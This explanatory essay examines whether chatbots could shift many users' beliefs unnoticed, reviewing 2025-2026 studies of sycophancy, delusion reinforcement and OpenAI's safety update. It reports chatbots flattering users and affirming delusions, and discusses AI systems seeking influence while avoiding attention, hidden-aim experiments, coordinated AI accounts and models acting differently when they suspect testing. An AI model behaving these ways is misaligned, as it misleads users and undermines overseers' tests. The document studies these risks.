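In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show which caused the other. Researchers can't easily force people to use a chatbot for a year or to give it up, but they can make use more likely. For example, they could offer a free subscription to a random half of a sample, then compare everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, with everyone who didn't. Only the offer differs between the groups, so a difference in beliefs must come from the extra use it led to.

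This method needs many participants. If the offer leads one person in five to start using the chatbot, and using it shifts those people by 0.1 standard deviations, the groups differ on average by only 0.02 standard deviations. The study would again need 39,000 people in each group.

Repeated surveys are cheaper. Researchers question the same people every few months about their beliefs and chatbot use, which at least shows which changed first. But a divorce might make someone both more suspicious and more dependent on a chatbot, and researchers could mistake one change for a cause of the other. It is also hard to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else that moves public opinion. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated forum in which language models played both 200 human users and 80 coordinated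 AI accounts. The individual posts looked normal, and the influence was visible only in the distribution of opinions. The researchers warn that a platform could mistake such a shift for a natural change of mind. Their simulation had no human participants, so it shows how the confusion could arise but not how often it does.

### What developers have tried so far

Developers have used parts of these designs on chatbots, mostly for other purposes. OpenAI's April 2025 A/B test and its trial with MIT both randomly assigned people to groups, but neither measured beliefs. Bengio and colleagues mention early studies that follow users of companion chatbots over time. Some studies of companion chatbots link heavy use to greater loneliness, while others detect no effect on emotional dependence or social health. No developer is known to have published a holdback test that surveyed users about their beliefs.

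## Whether an AI system could influence many people without conspicuous cases

Without such tests, people would have to learn about a chatbot's influence from its extreme cases, as they did in 2025. That influence could escape notice altogether if it reached many people, spared or calmed those near a crisis, left no shocking transcript, and changed something that nobody measures.

### How well chatbots fit the conditions

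Broad influence is plausible. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and experiments have found that one conversation can shift an ordinary user's opinions. People also ask chatbots for advice on matters where such a shift would be important. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an automated search of about 639,000 conversations, each with a different user, from March and April 2026. In about 6 per cent of them, the user asked what to do about a personal matter such as a job, an illness or a partner.

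An AI system can influence many people without pushing them toward extremes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others first talked with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, after talking with it, people who had leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who decided alone. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had predicted the opposite.

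This is good evidence that a flattering chatbot doesn't always drive people further in the direction they already lean. The chatbot's advice also made answers more accurate when a question had a correct answer. But it moved many people's choices at once, and away from the extremes. If a chatbot's advice favoured one kind of investment or one view of marriage, its users could converge on that view without anyone having a crisis.

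Sparing the people nearest a crisis is harder, because a developer can't easily tell who they are. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm that the Human Line Project collected through its website. Only 32.4 per cent mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 5.9 per cent a psychotic disorder. Those figures are probably too low, since relatives, partners and friends wrote almost half of the reports and rarely mentioned a diagnosis. But even among the 95 people who wrote about themselves, only eight mentioned a psychotic disorder. A chatbot that took special care only with users known to have had psychosis would have treated nearly all of them like any other user.

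A developer can train a chatbot to respond to signs of illness in the conversation. This works better for a user who writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts than for one who calmly explains a new theory of numbers.

A chatbot can easily influence people without producing a shocking transcript. In Anthropic's sample, an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations about personal guidance and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Newspapers would have little reason to report replies like these: Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's side, and sometimes helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

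Hardly anyone measures how such replies affect users. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing users afterwards. Organisations can also measure the wrong thing. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes hospital staff who used an AI tool to plan radiotherapy. The usual measures recorded short-term gains, while some planners began to rely on the tool's first suggestion and explored fewer alternatives. Lack of measurement is the easiest condition to remove, since one well-designed survey could reveal an influence that had gone unmeasured for years.

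### Three routes to unnoticed influence

A chatbot could come to meet all four conditions in three ways. Safety work could remove the replies that lead to crises but leave milder validation in place. Commercial pressure could have much the same effect if companies remove whatever causes a scandal and keep whatever else users like. A capable AI system could also seek influence while avoiding attention.

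An AI system could influence people without aiming to, and without anyone intending it. An engineer who trains a chatbot to stop confirming delusions wants to protect people, and may never consider what it tells everyone else. Commercial pressure can also lead to users being misled without anyone wanting that. Li and colleagues observe that on social media, ranking systems and engagement targets can shape harmful patterns of use without anyone intending them. They add that the same could happen with an AI assistant even when the user and the system are both pursuing reasonable goals.

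The safety route is the easiest to test because OpenAI made large changes after the 2025 scandal. If things happened this way, replies that fed delusions should have become much rarer while milder validation persisted.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on what makes a good reply. The company also began to redirect sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, an idea its researchers had proposed months earlier. It said the update had reduced undesired replies by 65 to 80 per cent.

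That range combines three areas, and OpenAI measured each in several ways.

| Area | Fewer undesired replies in actual use, compared with GPT-5 in August | Fewer undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
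| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The 65 to 80 per cent figure compares the updated GPT-5 with the 15 August version, not with GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits. When clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found a smaller improvement of 39 to 52 per cent. They agreed with one another on 71 to 77 per cent of ratings, so these figures are approximate too. The automated scores rose most, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Scores on such tests tend to rise sharply once developers work on the same cases.

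All of these figures describe replies. If ChatGPT gives 65 per cent fewer bad replies to people with signs of psychosis, the number of people who become deluded might fall by more than that or by less. One bad reply may do little harm to someone who also receives ten good ones, but a user determined to hear that he is right may keep asking until ChatGPT agrees.

The update also targeted only some false beliefs. OpenAI revised its Model Spec so that ChatGPT should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs "that potentially relate to mental or emotional distress". That wording does not cover a user who is wrong about his brother's motives but is not distressed, although the older rule against sycophancy still does. ChatGPT did not become more accurate in general either. In a test of short factual questions, its rate of false answers was 49 per cent before the update and 52 per cent after it.

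It is less clear whether fewer people were harmed. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, most of the 86 cases with a known starting date began between April and September 2025, which would fit a decline after the update. But the Human Line Project stopped collecting these reports on 2 February 2026, and symptoms had typically lasted four months, so many people who fell ill that winter would not yet have reported it.

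### How newer models did in independent tests

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested ChatGPT through its public website as well as the API, the interface most researchers use, which lets software send messages directly to a model. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half on the website and half through the API. Another language model played a user who had symptoms of psychosis or believed a conspiracy theory or a pseudo-scientific idea. On the website, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants graded each reply for four helpful behaviours and four harmful ones, including sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion.

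On the website, GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviour. It still averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn, on a scale of one to three points per instance. It pushed back more than GPT-4o did, but less often than it flattered. Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October API results with August results from SpiralBench, an automated test by co-author Sam Paech. In August, GPT-5 had produced roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and by October the ratio had reversed. The dates fall on either side of OpenAI's update, or close to it, so the reversal is probably independent evidence that the update made a large difference.

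The conversations that had harmed people provide a more realistic test. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 677 conversation histories, 589 of them distinct, from 18 users in the Stanford-led study of delusional chat logs. Each history was a passage of up to 20 messages. The researchers gave a newer model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, collected its reply, and then moved on to the next message in the original transcript. A language model judged whether each reply showed one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic feelings.

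| Model or transcript | Replies with delusional content | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts, mostly GPT-4o | 86% | 62% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | About 21% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | About 21% |

Every model showed less of this behaviour than the original transcripts, partly because the researchers had picked passages where the original chatbot behaved badly. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had been worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Other developers' models showed no steady improvement either. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a bond with the user in 27 per cent of replies, about twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

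Models still did worse in longer conversations. With 350 earlier messages added, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent. Moore and colleagues could not give the models the memories stored in users' accounts, so the test may underestimate how often some chatbots reinforce delusions in practice.

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports a study in which clinicians rated replies from three versions of ChatGPT to single messages, 79 suggesting psychosis and 79 neutral. With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate reply were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the neutral ones. With the paid GPT-5 version, inappropriate replies were still about nine times as common. The results show that people using the free version, who make up most of ChatGPT's users, had worse protection.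 The large ratios do not mean that most replies were bad, because almost any sensible reply to a neutral message is appropriate.

### Whether milder validation remained

*DelusionEval* offers some support for the safety route. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the share of replies with delusional content fell by about 69 per cent and the share of sycophantic replies by about 41 per cent. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.4 produced half as much delusional content but the same level of sycophancy. However, these conversations were with people experiencing delusions, and even the sycophancy was often extreme, with one of the behaviours counted being telling users that their ideas had great significance.

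*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for sycophancy in 390 everyday scenarios across work, health, science, relationships, family and public affairs. In one, a team leader whose colleague has missed a deadline suspects sabotage and wants help with a complaint. A language model plays the user over five messages and presses for agreement, and a second model grades the chatbot's replies. A reply fails if, for instance, it calls the colleague malicious without evidence.

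Eight recent models failed between 26 per cent (Grok 4.6) and 64 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the scenarios, with GPT-6 Astra failing 27 per cent. About two-thirds of the failures were mild, meaning that deleting one clause would have fixed the reply. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends, and 94 per cent of them came after the first reply, once the user had begun to press. The rates overstate how often models fail this way in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and, where they could, kept those that one of the eight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had already failed.

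Mild validation is therefore still common in 2026, at least when users push for it. Whether it has declined since GPT-4o is less certain, because *FIGS* compared only current models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

Anthropic's work is the clearest exception, since no death or lawsuit had drawn attention to sycophantic relationship advice. After finding so much sycophancy in conversations about relationships, the company trained its next models on invented scenarios of the same kind. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in the relationship conversations, and it improved on other topics too. Anthropic cautions that it changed many things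 between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. Even so, the company found and reduced a mild problem in ordinary conversations, which shows that safety work need not be limited to conspicuous cases.

None of these retests measures mild influence. *FIGS* tests the behaviour closest to it, but its users are language models with no beliefs to change. Anthropic studied real users but graded only what Claude wrote. Kirgis's team and *DelusionEval* looked at replies to people, real or simulated, who already held strange beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann did measure people's choices, but only minutes after the conversation. The retests show that the most dangerous replies became rarer in ChatGPT and that milder validation continued, but not whether that validation changes anyone's beliefs for long.

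### What commercial pressure rewards

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o shows that commercial pressure worked both for and against keeping the model available. The company removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after they protested (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*). It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. Some users were so attached to the model that they built their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

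In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave low use as its reason for retiring GPT-4o and did not mention delusions. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, partly because most users had no access to it. OpenAI also wrote that users' fondness for the model's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy" replies. A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by telling a user kindly that he is wrong. OpenAI was trying to keep what people had liked about GPT-4o without the behaviour that had led to lawsuits.

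*FIGS* also found that this balance is difficult to strike. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of failure for sycophancy fell from 64 to 7 per cent, but its rate of failure to acknowledge users' feelings properly rose from 5.5 to 42 per cent. Instructions that asked for both honesty and warmth reduced sycophancy to 25 per cent without making the model colder. A company that fears losing customers to a friendlier rival has a reason to choose the warmer version, even though it flatters more than the colder one.

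Commercial pressure doesn't favour unlimited flattery either. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that criticised them. Both results make sense if people like some validation but dislike obvious flattery. Commercial pressure would then favour a chatbot that is agreeable but never ridiculous, much like GG, the version of ChatGPT that drew no comparable protest.

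Lawsuits and bad publicity also prevent harm. Kirgis and colleagues point out that ChatGPT improved after intense criticism and litigation, and a company that wants to avoid news coverage of another death has to prevent deaths. The pressure is weaker for harms that attract little publicity. For example, a company gains little by preventing its chatbot from making marriages slightly worse, because nobody sues over that.

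### A system that aims at influence

The remaining route requires that a person who controls the system or, in principle, the system itself has a goal. The hidden-aim experiments show that a chatbot can successfully pursue a harmful purpose in a short conversation. They are not evidence that any widely used chatbot has a hidden aim, and training on users' approval explains the 2025 cases well enough without one.

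An ordinary sycophantic chatbot that meets the four conditions because of safety work or commercial pressure does so by accident, and may stop meeting them after the next update. A system that avoided attention would meet them more dependably, so the absence of scandal would be even weaker evidence of safety. According to company figures quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

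A randomised comparison of users' beliefs is more robust than a test of the AI system's replies, because it can reveal influence whether the cause was a training error, a commercial decision or an aim of the system itself.

### How rare crises would have to be

A simple equation shows how hard it is for a very large product to produce no noticed cases:

noticed cases per year = users × yearly risk of a crisis × chance that a crisis becomes public

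Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one crisis in a thousand becomes public. If each user's yearly risk is one in a million, the chatbot contributes to 1,000 crises a year, and the public hears of one. The expected number of public cases falls below one a year only if the risk is lower than that.

| Chance that a crisis becomes public | Yearly risk that produces one noticed case | Crises a year at that risk |
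|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

Nobody knows the true rates, but Scott Alexander roughly estimated one severe case per 100,000 people a year. Among a billion users, that would be 10,000 cases a year. If one in a thousand became publicly known, there would be ten known cases a year. If the risk then fell by 65 to 80 per cent, in line with OpenAI's figures for replies, two to four known cases a year would remain. The expected number would drop below one only if the risk fell by more than 90 per cent.

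The estimate that one crisis in a thousand becomes public may also be too low. At Alexander's rate, ChatGPT's 800 million users would have had about 8,000 such crises a year. The New York Times alone found nearly 50 cases, or about one for every 160. This comparison is crude because the two counts cover different kinds of cases. But if one crisis in 160 becomes public, a chatbot with a billion users would produce about one public case a year even if only one user in six million had a crisis each year.

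However, the chance that a case gets publicity varies. Reporters were looking for these cases in 2025, and they may lose interest. A crisis also becomes a news story about a chatbot only if the transcript looks bad. If a man becomes psychotic after months of mild, reasonable-sounding agreement from a chatbot, his family may read every message and find nothing to show a reporter.

Chance also matters when the expected number of noticed cases is small. If cases are independent, a chatbot that averages one noticed case a year would still have none in about 37 per cent of years. After a year with no noticed cases, a statistician could rule out an average above three with 95 per cent confidence. If one crisis in a thousand becomes public, as many as 3,000 crises could have occurred that year without anyone linking them to the chatbot.

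Smaller products are easier to overlook. A companion app with 10 million users and a yearly risk of one in 100,000 per user would contribute to 100 crises a year. If one in a thousand of those crises became public, the app would have a public case about once a decade. A hundred such apps would do as much harm as one chatbot with a billion users and the same risk per user, but nobody would see more than an isolated case at each company.

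The equation applies only to influence that sometimes ends in a crisis. A slight shift in party preference would produce no cases that anyone noticed, however many people it affected.

### What could expose the influence anyway

Influence that causes no crisis still leaves evidence in transcripts, which companies and users store and researchers can search again when they have new questions. The conversations in *DelusionEval* dated mostly from the time of GPT-4o, and researchers later used them to test models that did not exist at the time. A company worried about advice on marriage could likewise search last year's conversations. But as Li and colleagues note, a conversation history doesn't show how the user interpreted the replies, what other people advised or what happened afterwards.

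Researchers can compare rival chatbots. *FIGS* gave eight models the same scenarios, and the most sycophantic failed more than twice as many as the least. Such a test would reveal an unusual chatbot if it covered the right subject, but it would miss a tendency that all chatbots share. If they all encouraged people to see their exes as narcissists, for example, none would stand out. Chatbots may share such tendencies because developers train them in similar ways. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot in their experiment was about as sycophantic as the average of the 54 others.

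A company's staff can look for problems directly, as Anthropic's did when they found the sycophancy in relationship advice. If a company tried to conceal an influence it knew about, employees might talk to reporters, as several at OpenAI did. Outsiders can also do useful work with few resources. Kirgis's team needed only subscriptions, a simulated user and research assistants to copy messages by hand.

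Outside auditors still have trouble testing what people actually use. GPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on ChatGPT's website, though OpenAI offered that API version as a way to evaluate the website's model. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o instead behaved much better when retested than it had in the original conversations. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outsiders can therefore no longer test the model with the website's instructions and users' stored memories. To find out how a chatbot affects its users, auditors have to study it while people are still using it.
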